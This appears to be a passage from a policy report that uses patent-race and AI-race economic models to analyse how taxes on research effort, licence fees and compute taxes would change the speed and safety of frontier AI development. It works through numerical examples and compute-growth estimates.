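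The companies' employees haven't asked for a unilateral stop either. In July, more than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause.

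The US Treasury's objection to a pause, as Axios quotes it, is that "the Chinese won't pause". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own choices affect whether its opponent races. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a version of this disagreement by supposing that a firm's rival may be a type that never stops. In their example, where the hazard is twice the proportional gain from scaling and each firm immediately sees what the other does, a firm does better by stopping first if the chance that its rival would follow is above about 5 per cent. That threshold is higher if the hazard is lower or detection is slower. The Treasury's argument therefore requires either near-certainty that China wouldn't follow a US pause or a much lower estimate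 of the danger.

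## What do patent-race models say about taxing research effort?

Without the danger and the choice of safety, the AI race becomes a patent race, an older problem in economics in which rival firms choose how much to spend to be first with an invention. The first firm to finish gets the patent and, in the simplest version, the others get nothing. Gan's AI model builds on this literature, and so does Fudenberg and Koh's. Patent races are useful for studying a tax on research effort because effort is the only thing the firms choose.

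### Buying a chance of finishing

In these models, the date a firm finishes an invention is random. Its spending x determines its success rate h(x), which is the chance per year of finishing, given that nobody has finished yet. A firm working alone at a rate of 0.2 takes five years on average. If two such firms compete, their rates add, so the first one finishes in two and a half years on average, and each wins half the time.

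The running example below uses h = 0.2√x, so a firm must quadruple its spending to double its success rate. The prize V is 10 and the discount rate r is 0.05 a year. (Jensen and colleagues used r for the price of compute.) The units of money are arbitrary, and the numbers don't represent any real industry.

The two standard models differ in when the firm pays. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm commit all its spending at the start. If its rivals have a combined success rate of a, its payoff is

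Vh/(r + h + a) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation with the same main title, make x a yearly cost that each firm pays until somebody wins. The payoff becomes

(Vh − x)/(r + h + a).

This change reverses the effect of a new rival on each firm's effort. The figures below, like all those in the running example, are this report's own calculations from the published payoffs.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
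|---|---|---|
| Loury: spending per firm, paid once | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Loury: average time to the first finish | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Lee and Wilde: spending per firm per year | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Lee and Wilde: average time to the first finish | 3.4 years | 2.0 years |

In Loury's race, another rival makes it less likely that the money a firm has sunk will pay off, so the firm risks less. In Lee and Wilde's race, the firm's bill stops when the race does, and the firm compares winning now with staying in. Write π for the value of its place in the race. The firm raises its spending until

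h′(x)·(V − π) = 1,

where h′ is the extra success rate that one more unit of spending buys. Winning brings in V but ends the firm's place in the race, so the net gain is V − π. In the example, a third firm lowers π from 2.71 to 1.78. Waiting is worth less than before, so each firm tries harder to finish.

In both models, the race still ends sooner with three firms than with two, so a tax heavy enough to drive a firm out would slow it. In Loury's model, the remaining firms would each spend more, which would undo some of the delay. Loury also finds that too many firms enter. A flat fee could discourage entry, but it would not change the effort of a firm that stays.

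### Why do the firms spend too much?

If the two firms in Lee and Wilde's race could agree on their spending and share the proceeds, they would each spend 0.15 a year instead of 0.53, and the race would last 6.4 years on average instead of 3.4. Each firm's payoff would rise from 2.71 to 3.05, because the firms would save more in research costs than they would lose by collecting the same prize later.

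The firms don't reach the joint optimum on their own because a firm that wins also ends its rival's place in the race. The winner counts only the loss of its own place, worth 2.71, so it values a win at 10 − 2.71 = 7.29. At the joint optimum, the two places together are worth 6.10, so the pair gains only 10 − 6.10 = 3.90 when one firm finishes. Each firm therefore pays for speed that is worth much less to the pair than to itself.

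Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, separate two motives in a race of this kind. The profit incentive is what a firm would spend if its rival did nothing, and the competitive threat is what it would spend if its rival were about to win. In the example these are 0.25 and 1.00 a year. Without a tax, each firm spends 0.53, so having a rival roughly doubles its spending.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also studied races in 1980, including one without luck. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum 1989) likens that race to an auction in which each firm bids a completion date, earlier dates cost more, and the earliest date wins. Identical firms overspend because they keep outbidding each other until the cost of finishing equals the value of the prize. But if one firm has even a small advantage, the other knows it will be outbid, and the leader can proceed almost as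 if it were alone. Inequality between the firms can therefore remove most of the overspending that a tax would correct.

Reinganum's survey also notes that the basic models all assume that firms are identical, that extra effort eventually brings diminishing returns, and that the winner takes everything, with no benefit spilling over to the losers. The case for a tax on effort depends heavily on the last assumption.

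### The tax that slows the race to the joint optimum

Now let a government charge t for every unit of money a firm spends on research, so that a unit of effort costs 1 + t. Lee and Wilde's payoff becomes

(Vh − (1 + t)x)/(r + h + a) = (1 + t) × ([V/(1 + t)]h − x)/(r + h + a).

The factor 1 + t in front multiplies every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change which level of spending is best. The firms therefore behave as if they were in an untaxed race for a smaller prize, V/(1 + t). For example, a 50 per cent tax on effort slows them as much as cutting the prize from 10 to 6.67 would. This equivalence is exact for any h and follows from Lee and Wilde's payoff, which contains no tax.

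The tax slows both firms, and each slows further because its rival does. If its rival kept spending 0.53, a firm paying a 96 per cent tax would cut its own spending to about 0.18. Because the rival is taxed too, both end up spending 0.15.

To find the tax that brings them to the joint optimum, compare the two conditions for stopping. A taxed firm raises its spending until h′(V − π) = 1 + t, where π is now its value after tax. The two firms acting together would stop at h′(V − W) = 1, where W is the value of the whole race to both. At the optimum h′ is the same in both equations, so dividing one by the other gives

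1 + t = (V − π)/(V − W).

With two equal firms, π = (Vh − (1 + t)x)/(r + 2h) and W = 2(Vh − x)/(r + 2h). Putting these in and collecting the terms in 1 + t leaves

1 + t = V(r + h)/(rV + x),

with h and x both taken at the joint optimum. In the example, h = 0.078 and x = 0.152, so 1 + t = 1.281/0.652 = 1.96, a tax of about 96 per cent.

| Tax on effort | Spending per firm per year | Average time to finish | Payoff per firm if the government keeps the tax | Payoff per firm if it refunds the tax |
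|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 3.4 years | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.0 years | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 96% | 0.15 | 6.4 years | 2.34 | 3.05 |
| 200% | 0.07 | 9.4 years | 2.05 | 2.95 |

Firms that would gain from slowing down together might still lobby against a tax that slows them down, because unless they get the money back, they end up worse off than in the untaxed race (last two columns). With a refund they gain, but the refund has to be a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what each firm spends, or it would cancel the tax.

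A government would struggle to find the right rate, since it would need to know the prize and how well money buys progress. If the prize were 20 instead of 10, the formula would give a rate of 149 per cent. But in the model, a tax at the wrong rate can still help. A 50 per cent tax achieves 86 per cent of the ideal tax's joint gain, and even a tax of twice the ideal rate leaves the firms better off than no tax if they get a refund.

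The timing of the costs matters more. In Loury's race, each firm makes a single payment, x, at the start, and the same steps give a simpler formula, t = h/r. With the same h, V and r, the ideal tax is 239 per cent, and it moves the average finish from 2.2 to 4.2 years. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one for the other race, where x is a yearly cost. Because firms in Loury's race pay up front, the tax has to come before they commit their money. AI developers have both kinds of cost. They pay for a data centre largely in advance and for its electricity month by month, so a tax on new chips wouldn't affect chips already installed, while a tax on electricity could still change how much a developer runs them.

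### Taxing the winner, or consoling the loser

In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) solves a two-firm race of the Lee and Wilde type and reaches the joint optimum by changing the prizes. In his winner-take-all example, the prize is 0.23 and the firms take three years on average, but about 5.9 years would be best for them jointly. Cutting the prize to 0.1122 brings them to that optimum. By the division rule above, this cut has the same effect on effort as a tax of about 105 per cent. Applying the tax formula to his numbers gives nearly the same answer.

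He also shows that the firms choose the same effort as under the prize cut if the winner gets 0.158 and the loser 0.0727. These add up to roughly the original prize, so the scheme needs no outside money. Being in the race is then worth 0.0727 to each firm, compared with 0.0641 if nobody intervenes and 0.0269 if the government cuts the prize and keeps the difference. In the running example, the equivalent scheme takes about 30 per cent of the winner's prize and gives it to the loser. It slows the firms as much as the 96 per cent tax on effort, and nobody has to measure research spending.

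The transfer works because it makes losing less bad, much as lower rivalry does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Raising the loser's payoff can also remove the case for a tax. Doraszelski proves that when the firms capture the invention's whole value between them, they overspend only if the loser's payoff is below the value of still being in the race. If losing is worth more than staying in the race, each firm would prefer the other to do the research, and both spend too little. The running example changes as follows when the winner still gets 10 but the loser also gets something.

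| Loser's payoff | Spending per firm per year | Joint optimum | What restores the optimum | Average time to finish, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 96% tax | 3.4 and 6.4 years |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Nothing | 5.0 and 5.0 years |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 63% subsidy | 7.5 and 4.2 years |

The bottom row describes an invention that the loser can copy immediately and for free. Doraszelski's own example of this case has the same pattern, with each firm's effort at 0.0726 when 0.1290 would be best.

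Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, found similar effects in a race with a deadline, where firms can change their effort over time. A larger reward for the winner makes every firm work faster, and a larger reward for imitators makes them work more slowly. With perfect patents, adding rivals raises each firm's effort, as in Lee and Wilde's model, but when imitation is profitable, adding rivals may lower it. A government considering a tax on AI research would therefore have to judge how much a second-place developer gets. If that developer can copy most of the leader's methods within months and sell a similar product, the middle or bottom row fits better than the top one. If the leader locks in its customers or uses its system to pull further ahead, the top row fits better.

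### When the public wants the invention sooner

The joint optimum is the best outcome for the firms, but it may not be the best for the public. Customers often value an invention at more than they pay for it, and other firms learn from the research. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which the median yearly return was 56 per cent for society and 25 per cent for the innovator. In the earlier winner-take-all race with a prize of 10, the untaxed firms would be spending the right amount if the invention were worth about 28.5 to society as a whole. If it were worth more, they would be too slow even while racing each other, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

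Doraszelski also gives reasons why society's gain might be smaller than the firms'. For example, a firm may build up patents around its main invention to block improvements by others or keep new competitors out. We can't tell from the race alone whether society's gain is larger or smaller than the firms'. People would disagree enormously about this for AI, since the same system might speed up medical progress and cause a catastrophe.

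The best-known result that supports a tax comes from trade policy. *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1992) studies firms in different countries that compete to monopolise an export market. A government has a strategic reason to subsidise its own firms, because their success comes partly at foreigners' expense. If it has more than one firm in the race, it also has a corrective reason to tax them, because they waste money racing each other. Bagwell and Staiger conclude that a subsidy is likely to be attractive only when the number of domestic firms is low. They find both reasons whether research mainly improves a firm's average result or mainly makes the result more variable.

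These models don't tell a government what tax rate to set. Reinganum (1983), in *Practical Implications of Game Theoretic Models of R and D*, surveyed the early models and found that each had clear implications, but that together they left considerable controversy that only empirical tests could settle. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's model give opposite answers about rivals, which shows how much can depend on a single assumption. The direction of a tax's effect on effort is more certain than the ideal size of the tax, since dividing the prize by 1 + t works in both models.

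### A race in which nobody is ahead

In these models, no firm can be ahead of another. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D Race with Knowledge Accumulation*, explains that this is because what a firm has learned from past research has no effect on its chance of success today. A firm that has spent heavily for five years is in the same position as one that started this morning. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) had made a similar point, objecting that such a contest isn't really a race if no firm can pull ahead. The models therefore can't show a firm reducing its effort because it has fallen behind, or a tax widening the gap between first and second.

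The models also leave out disaster. A crude way to include it is to assume that whoever finishes first imposes an expected loss of 5 on the public, half the value of the prize. The best spending then falls to 0.06 a year per firm, the average time to finish lengthens to ten years, and the tax needed to reach that level of spending rises from 96 to 220 per cent. If the expected loss were as large as the prize, the best spending would be zero. No finite tax would achieve that in the example, because the first units of research are so productive that a firm would always buy some.

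Even this addition leaves out the shared disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models and in Gan's, because the loss falls on outsiders and the firms carry on as before. Gan compares racing labs with labs under a common rule on research to estimate how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize, the motive that patent-race models describe. If full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between the two cases. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent.

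Those shares depend on whether he first removes the contest or the other cause of the gap, which is that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap when the danger is higher and 44 per cent when it is lower. Patent-race models therefore cover a large part of the problem in his scenario, though perhaps less than half of it in the lower-danger case.

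Gan holds the labs' safety effort fixed in that comparison, and the patent-race models don't include safety effort. A firm in Lee and Wilde's race can't finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, or use a delay to take more. The 96 per cent tax delays the invention by three years on average but doesn't change how dangerous it is.

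## Does a flat licence fee slow the race as a compute tax does?

A flat licence fee would be easier to collect than a tax on research effort, because the government could charge every frontier developer the same amount without measuring effort. But the 96 per cent tax slowed the race in the Lee and Wilde model by raising the cost of each further unit of effort, which a flat fee does not change. The fee's effect depends on what a developer must do to stop paying it. The race models include no such fee, so the fee results below are derived from their equations and do not appear in the original papers.

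### Paying once, to enter

Lee and Wilde's full payoff includes an upfront cost F, which the running example left out:

(Vh − x)/(r + h + a) − F

An entry fee adds to F, which doesn't depend on the firm's yearly spending x, so once a firm has entered, it races as fast as it would without the fee.

The fee can therefore slow the race only by keeping firms out. A firm enters if its place in the race is worth more than the fee, and each extra rival lowers that value. With a prize of 10 and the running example's other numbers, the outcome is as follows.

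| Entry fee | Firms that enter | Spending per firm per year | Average time to the first finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 to 1.78 | Three | 0.68 | 2.0 years |
| 1.78 to 2.71 | Two | 0.53 | 3.4 years |
| 2.71 to 5.00 | One | 0.25 | 10 years |
| Above 5.00 | None | None | Never |

Fees of 1.8 and 2.7 have the same effect on speed, but a slightly higher fee nearly triples the length of the race. No entry fee, whatever its size, produces the 6.4-year race that would suit two firms best. The same thresholds apply to developers already in the race if they must pay or leave, because they cannot recover what they have already spent in either case. If the government exempts them, the fee stops only newcomers.

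Most models suggest that having fewer labs is safer. Gan finds that each extra lab makes the others race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divide a fixed pool of resources among firms and find that more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms.

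Polborn (2025) reached a different result in an earlier model. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes every firm less reckless. A fee that cut the field from three firms to two would therefore increase the danger, and a fee would help only if it left a single firm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, so competition can also produce too little entry.

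If firms can't borrow to pay a licence fee, it keeps some out and leaves those that stay with fewer resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm with fewer resources always arrives later, but whether it is also safer depends on the number of firms. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then invest in both speed and precautions. By taking resources from those firms, a fee could make them less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Refunding the fee to every firm that paid it would cancel the deterrent, so a government that wanted to do both would have to cap the number of licences.

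Firms in that model are also harder to deter. A catastrophe harms them whether or not they take part, so in a crowded race they carry on even when they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. To deter a firm, the fee has to exceed what it gains by racing rather than staying out, which may be large even when the firm expects the race to leave it worse off overall.

### Would many teams take part anyway?

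Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, doubt that the field will ever be large. Theirs is also one of the few race models with a tax in it. Two teams invest x₁ and x₂ in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches humans at all kinds of problem. Economists call this an all-pay contest, because the loser pays for its investment too. Team 1 wins a prize of 1 with probability

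a₁x₁/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

where a₁ is the best chance its technology could ever give it and b₁ is the difficulty of the problem. Each unit of investment costs c₁. The teams don't maximise profit. Each tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting a loss.

Team 1 breaks even when the two teams' investments add up to a₁/c₁ − b₁, so it invests until the total reaches that level. The team with the higher break-even total can keep investing past the point where its rival would lose money. Suppose a is 0.4 for team 1 and 0.3 for team 2, with b = 1 and c = 0.05 for both. Team 1 breaks even at a total of 7 and team 2 at 5. Team 1 therefore invests 7 and has a 35 per cent chance of success, while team 2 stays out because it would lose money on any investment. With more teams, only those tied for the highest break-even total can take part.

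This depends on the teams' goals. If team 1 maximises its profit instead, it invests only 1.5, and team 2 enters with 3.5. Naudé and Dimitri prove that both teams can take part in such a case. The numbers are illustrative and not theirs.

Naudé and Dimitri propose a tax that takes a share t of the winner's prize, with a higher t for a less friendly AGI. Team 1's break-even total becomes (1 − t)a₁/c₁ − b₁. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, the team invests 3 instead of 7, and its chance of success falls from 35 to 30 per cent. At 87.5 per cent, it gives up. They combine the tax with public procurement, in which governments pay for AI research and write safety requirements into the contracts. Procurement could also provide a second prize for useful systems that fall short of AGI. They prefer a high tax on unfriendly AGI together with public purchase of friendly AGI, which they admit comes close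 to nationalisation.

In the model, a tax lowers investment and the chance that anybody builds AGI. The model doesn't show that the AGI would be friendlier, because the teams choose only how much to invest, even though the tax rate depends on friendliness. In the example, the tax also doesn't reduce the number of competitors, because only one team takes part even without it.

The second prize counteracts the tax. If a lesser system is worth 0.4 and team 1's best chance of building one is 0.5, the team invests 11 instead of 7, and its chance of building AGI rises slightly. Naudé and Dimitri accept that a second prize makes AGI more likely and treat this as a reason for more public control. In their equations, a tax is equivalent to a negative second prize, so the two policies can serve the same aim only if the government can tell friendly projects from unfriendly ones.

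If it can do so early enough, the recommendation is stronger than the model shows. Suppose the winner keeps a share of the prize equal to its friendliness score, and the score is 0.5 for team 1 and 0.8 for team 2. Team 2 now breaks even at 3.8 and team 1 at 3, so the technically weaker but friendlier team races alone. But no government has such a score, and if the winner's AGI is unfriendly enough to threaten humanity, collecting the tax afterwards won't help.

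A flat fee slows investment in this contest. Team 1 expects no profit, so it can pay the fee only by investing less, and a fee of 0.05 cuts its investment from 7 to about 5.8. Fees leave investment unchanged only when a firm would have some profit left over.

### Paying every year until somebody wins

Now let each firm in the Lee and Wilde race pay a fee f every year until the race ends. Its payoff becomes

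(Vh − x − f)/(r + h + a).

The fee makes being in the race worth less, as a third rival would, so each firm spends more to finish sooner. With two firms and a fee of 0.3, each firm raises its spending from about 0.53 to about 0.68 a year, and the average race shortens from 3.4 to 3.0 years.

The 96 per cent tax on effort collects about 0.15 a year from each firm and lengthens the average race to 6.4 years. A flat yearly fee of 0.15 raises about the same money but shortens the race to 3.2 years.

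Raising the fee makes firms leave together rather than one at a time, because each firm stays as long as some level of spending makes Vh − x larger than f, regardless of its rivals. In the example, both firms stay and the race lasts about 2.5 years if the fee is just below 1, and both leave if it is just above 1. A yearly fee can remove one firm at a time only if entering also costs something. If entry costs 2, both firms enter without the yearly fee, but only one enters with a fee of 0.3, and the average time to finish rises from 3.4 to 7.4 years. So the same fee can shorten the race if developers have already paid to enter and lengthen it if they haven't.

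The result doesn't depend on Lee and Wilde's treatment of research costs. In Loury's race, where firms pay for research in advance, a yearly fee of 0.3 raises each firm's research budget from 1.24 to 1.37.

The effect of a flat licence fee depends on who pays it after the race ends. If every firm owes the fee for ever, win or lose, finishing saves nothing and effort doesn't change. If the winner keeps paying but the losers stop, the fee reduces the value of winning, and a fee of 0.05 a year lowers spending from 0.53 to 0.46. A frontier licence might well work this way, since the winner would presumably keep running the system that needs the licence. A fee on development alone is dangerous because a developer can escape it by finishing.

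### Paying for ever

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the race has no finish line, and a firm keeps scaling as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard. Suppose profit is 100 per period, one more period of scaling would permanently raise it by 5, and the hazard is 6 per cent. The firm stops because the 5 per cent gain is smaller than the hazard.

Suppose the firm must also pay a permanent licence fee of 25, whether or not it scales. Scaling still adds 5, but a catastrophe would now destroy a profit of 75 instead of 100, because the firm would no longer owe the fee if it ceased to exist. The break-even risk of catastrophe is therefore 5/75, or about 6.7 per cent, so the firm continues.

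Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the proportional gain from scaling is higher at every level of technology, neither their upper nor their lower bound on the frontier can fall. A permanent fee raises the gain in this way. In their example with an upper bound at time 3.47, a fee equal to half a firm's starting profit would move that bound to 3.89 and raise the chance of disaster by the time of the bound from 78 to 85 per cent. That fee is very large, and a fee of 1 on a profit of 100 would raise the proportional gain only from 5 to 5.05 per cent.

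A profit tax at a constant rate does not change the stopping point, because it reduces the gain and the profit at risk in the same proportion. The tax on the winner's prize slowed the patent race because the firms still paid the full cost of their research. If they could deduct that cost at the same rate, the tax would not change their effort either.

The rule also gives a condition for a capability tax to work. Write P for profit and T for the tax, and P′ and T′ for how much each would rise with one more period of scaling. The developer compares the hazard with (P′ − T′)/(P − T). This is smaller than the untaxed ratio P′/P only when

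T′/T > P′/P.

The tax has to grow proportionally faster than profit. A constant charge per unit of capability could easily fail to do so. If doubling capability tripled profit but only doubled the charge, the tax would encourage scaling. A government would have to know how profit grows with capability to set the tax schedule, and a schedule that worked one year might stop working after a commercial breakthrough.

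### Paying only while advancing

A fee that lapses when a developer stops scaling has the opposite effect. It makes the developer stop sooner, because stopping saves the fee and leaves the profit intact. At a discount rate of 5 per cent per period, a permanent gain of 5 per period is worth 100 today. If another period of scaling also incurs a fee of 25, the net gain is 75. The profit at risk is 100 per period for ever, worth 2,000, so the firm stops once the hazard passes 75/2,000, or 3.75 per cent. Without the fee, it would continue until the hazard passed 5 per cent.

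The table compares charges that all take 25 from a profit of 100 at the start.

| Charge | Amount after one more period of scaling | Highest hazard at which the firm continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| Permanent licence fee | 25 | 6.7% |
| Profit tax of 25 per cent | 26.25 | 5% |
| Capability tax growing by 2 per cent | 25.50 | 6% |
| Capability tax growing by 10 per cent | 27.50 | 3.3% |
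| Fee that lapses on stopping | 25, or nothing if the firm stops | 3.75% |

A lapsing fee weakens as the industry grows. If profit and the gain from scaling both doubled while the fee stayed at 25, the firm would continue up to a hazard of about 4.4 per cent. The fee also needs a definition of stopping that a tax office can check. The government could define advancing as running any training job above a certain size, though developers might then split their work into smaller jobs. It would also have to charge by the week or the month, because a real developer, unlike a firm in the model, might stop just before an annual bill and resume the next day.

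A tax on training compute already does some of this, because a developer owes it only if it trains models. A tax on all compute is less well targeted, because the part charged on serving customers continues after the developer stops scaling. If customers don't cover that part, it also reduces the profit that a catastrophe would destroy.

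## Does an equal tax change anything except the finish date?

A uniform compute tax charges every developer the same rate. Whether it changes more than the finish date depends on how the leader's margin is measured. In a race model, the outcome can depend on the ratio of the developers' capabilities, the difference between them, or the number of months between their finish dates.

The tax can be stated as a percentage of the price of compute. A developer with a fixed budget can then buy about 17 per cent less compute under a 20 per cent tax (1/1.2 is about 0.83) and 50 per cent less under a 100 per cent tax.

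### When the ratio decides

For Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total capability, and its capability is B·C^β. Economists call a race of this type a Tullock contest. If a tax divides every developer's compute by k, it divides every capability by k^β, and that factor cancels:

q₁ = (p₁/k^β)/(p₁/k^β + p₂/k^β) = p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

With β = 0.5, a leader with 100 units of compute against its rival's 50 wins 59 per cent of the time. After a 100 per cent tax they have 50 and 25, and the leader still wins 59 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their equations.

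The developers would also have no reason to change their budgets if they cared only about winning and about the bill. Write M for what a developer spends on compute, tax included. Both developers pay the same price, so the ratio of their compute equals the ratio of their spending. The tax therefore doesn't change how M affects the chance of winning, and the best M is the same as before. Each developer spends the same money and gets less compute for it. (With safety back in the payoff, the chance of disaster can change even if the odds of winning don't, because safety research uses compute too.)

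The cancellation requires β to be the same for every developer and capability to be a power of compute. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) shows more generally that a contest can depend only on the ratio of outputs and still be sensitive to an equal cut in inputs. For example, suppose capability is the logarithm of compute and two developers have 100 and 10 units. The leader's chance of winning is 67 per cent. If a tax halves both amounts, that chance rises to 71 per cent, because the cut takes a larger share of the weaker developer's capability.

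An equal tax also changes the chances of winning when a developer has a head start that the tax doesn't reduce. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) gives an example in which a contestant's weight is 1 plus its effort. With efforts of 2, 1 and 0, the three contestants have 50, 33 and 17 per cent chances of winning. Halving every effort changes these to 44, 33 and 22 per cent. An AI developer's existing models and methods might act like the 1 in this formula, in which case an equal tax would make the developers' chances more equal.

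### When the difference decides

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety can be at most D/e, where D is the leader's margin and e is the level of rivalry. In the earlier example, D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, and the two teams' capabilities might be 0.8 and 0.6.

| | Leader | Second team | Margin D | Highest safety D/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
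| Both teams lose 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Both teams keep 75 per cent | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 70% |

The leader ends up at 0.6 under either tax, but only the proportional cut makes it less safe. The same thing happens on average when teams draw their capabilities at random. Multiplying every capability by 0.75 lowers µ from 1 to 0.75, and with two teams and e = 0.5 the chance of disaster rises from 42 to 52 per cent. (These are calculations from the published model, which has no compute in it.)

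The row that applies to a compute tax depends on how capability grows with compute. If capability is proportional to compute, a 33 per cent tax with fixed budgets multiplies both teams' capabilities by 0.75, and safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If capability grows with the square root of compute, a 78 per cent tax has the same effect. But if every doubling of compute adds the same amount to capability, taxing both teams at the same rate subtracts the same amount from each team's capability, and safety stays at 0.4.

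The proportional cut does harm because it shrinks the leader's margin but not what a team gains by skimping on safety. Dropping all precautions still adds one unit to a team's score. If precautions mainly use taxed compute, the gain from skimping might also shrink by a quarter. The second team would then have to give up as much safety as before to catch up, and the leader could stay at 0.4.

In some contests, the odds of winning depend only on the differences between competitors' efforts, so adding the same amount to everyone's effort doesn't change the odds. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) proves that, under a few other conditions, this is true exactly when performance is effort plus luck that doesn't depend on effort.

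### When months decide

Gan applies this kind of contest to finish dates. In his calibration, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, or about 2.5 for a one-year lead. If every lab finishes a month later, nobody's odds change because the leads stay the same.

To see how many months a tax costs, suppose a developer needs a certain amount of compute to finish, and that the amount it can buy doubles every d months. A tax at rate τ divides what it can buy by 1 + τ. It then has to wait until growth makes up the difference, which takes

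d × log₂(1 + τ) months.

If a developer's compute doubles every six months, a 20 per cent tax delays the developer by about 1.6 months and a 100 per cent tax by six months. If both developers' compute grows at this rate, an equal tax delays both by the same amount and the lead does not change.

The developers lose these months only once. After that, their compute grows as fast as it would have without the tax. To keep slowing them down, a government would have to keep raising the rate. Lengthening the doubling time of their compute from six months to twelve would take a tax of 100 per cent after one year and 300 per cent after two.

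The best figures for d come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time. Based on its reports, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The compute used in frontier language models' training runs has grown faster, roughly fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate.

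| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Lost to a 20% tax | Lost to a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | 1.4 months | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's computing power; Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 6 months | 1.6 months | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.0 months | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of new AI chips worldwide | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.4 months | 9 months |

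Compute is probably growing faster than spending, since newer chips do more computation per dollar. OpenAI's power capacity, for instance, tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled.

Under the formula, a lab finishes as soon as its current compute is high enough. If progress accumulates over the whole race, a tax that starts with the race delays the finish by less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that, with compute doubling every six months, a lab due to finish in month 18 would finish 4.1 months late if it halved its research compute. By his equations, the cut in compute caused by a 20 per cent tax would delay the lab by about one month.

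They also show that the delay isn't quite equal. Take a leader that would finish in month 18 and a rival that would finish in month 21. If a 100 per cent tax halves the research compute of both, the leader loses 4.1 months and the rival 4.4, so the lead grows from 3 months to 3.3. If compute didn't grow at all, the leader would lose 7.5 months and the lead would grow to 4.2. A lead in months therefore survives an equal tax unchanged only if growing compute soon makes up for the cut. (The rival's dates are worked out from Gan's formula.)

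### Why one rate can cause unequal delays

Developers' compute also grows at different speeds. If their compute grew only as fast as their spending, a 100 per cent tax would delay OpenAI by 7.6 months and Anthropic by six. At a 20 per cent rate, their delays would differ by less than half a month.

A developer may also avoid the delay altogether by spending more. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so a 20 per cent tax would have added about $1.8 billion to its costs. It had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in that period, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The tax would have made that loss much larger, but Anthropic was growing so fast that it could probably have raised the money. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centres, and lenders agreed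 to much of it before the company's revenue began to grow rapidly. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

If every developer spent more and chip makers couldn't increase production, the developers as a group would still get all the chips. The tax would then come mostly out of the chip makers' profits and wouldn't delay any developer. If only some developers could raise the money, they would gain on the others.

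Contracts can delay a tax's effect on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that several of its largest contracts require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. A new tax would cost Anthropic money immediately but might not reduce its compute for a year or more. However, Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A developer that rented mostly on such terms could cut back much sooner.

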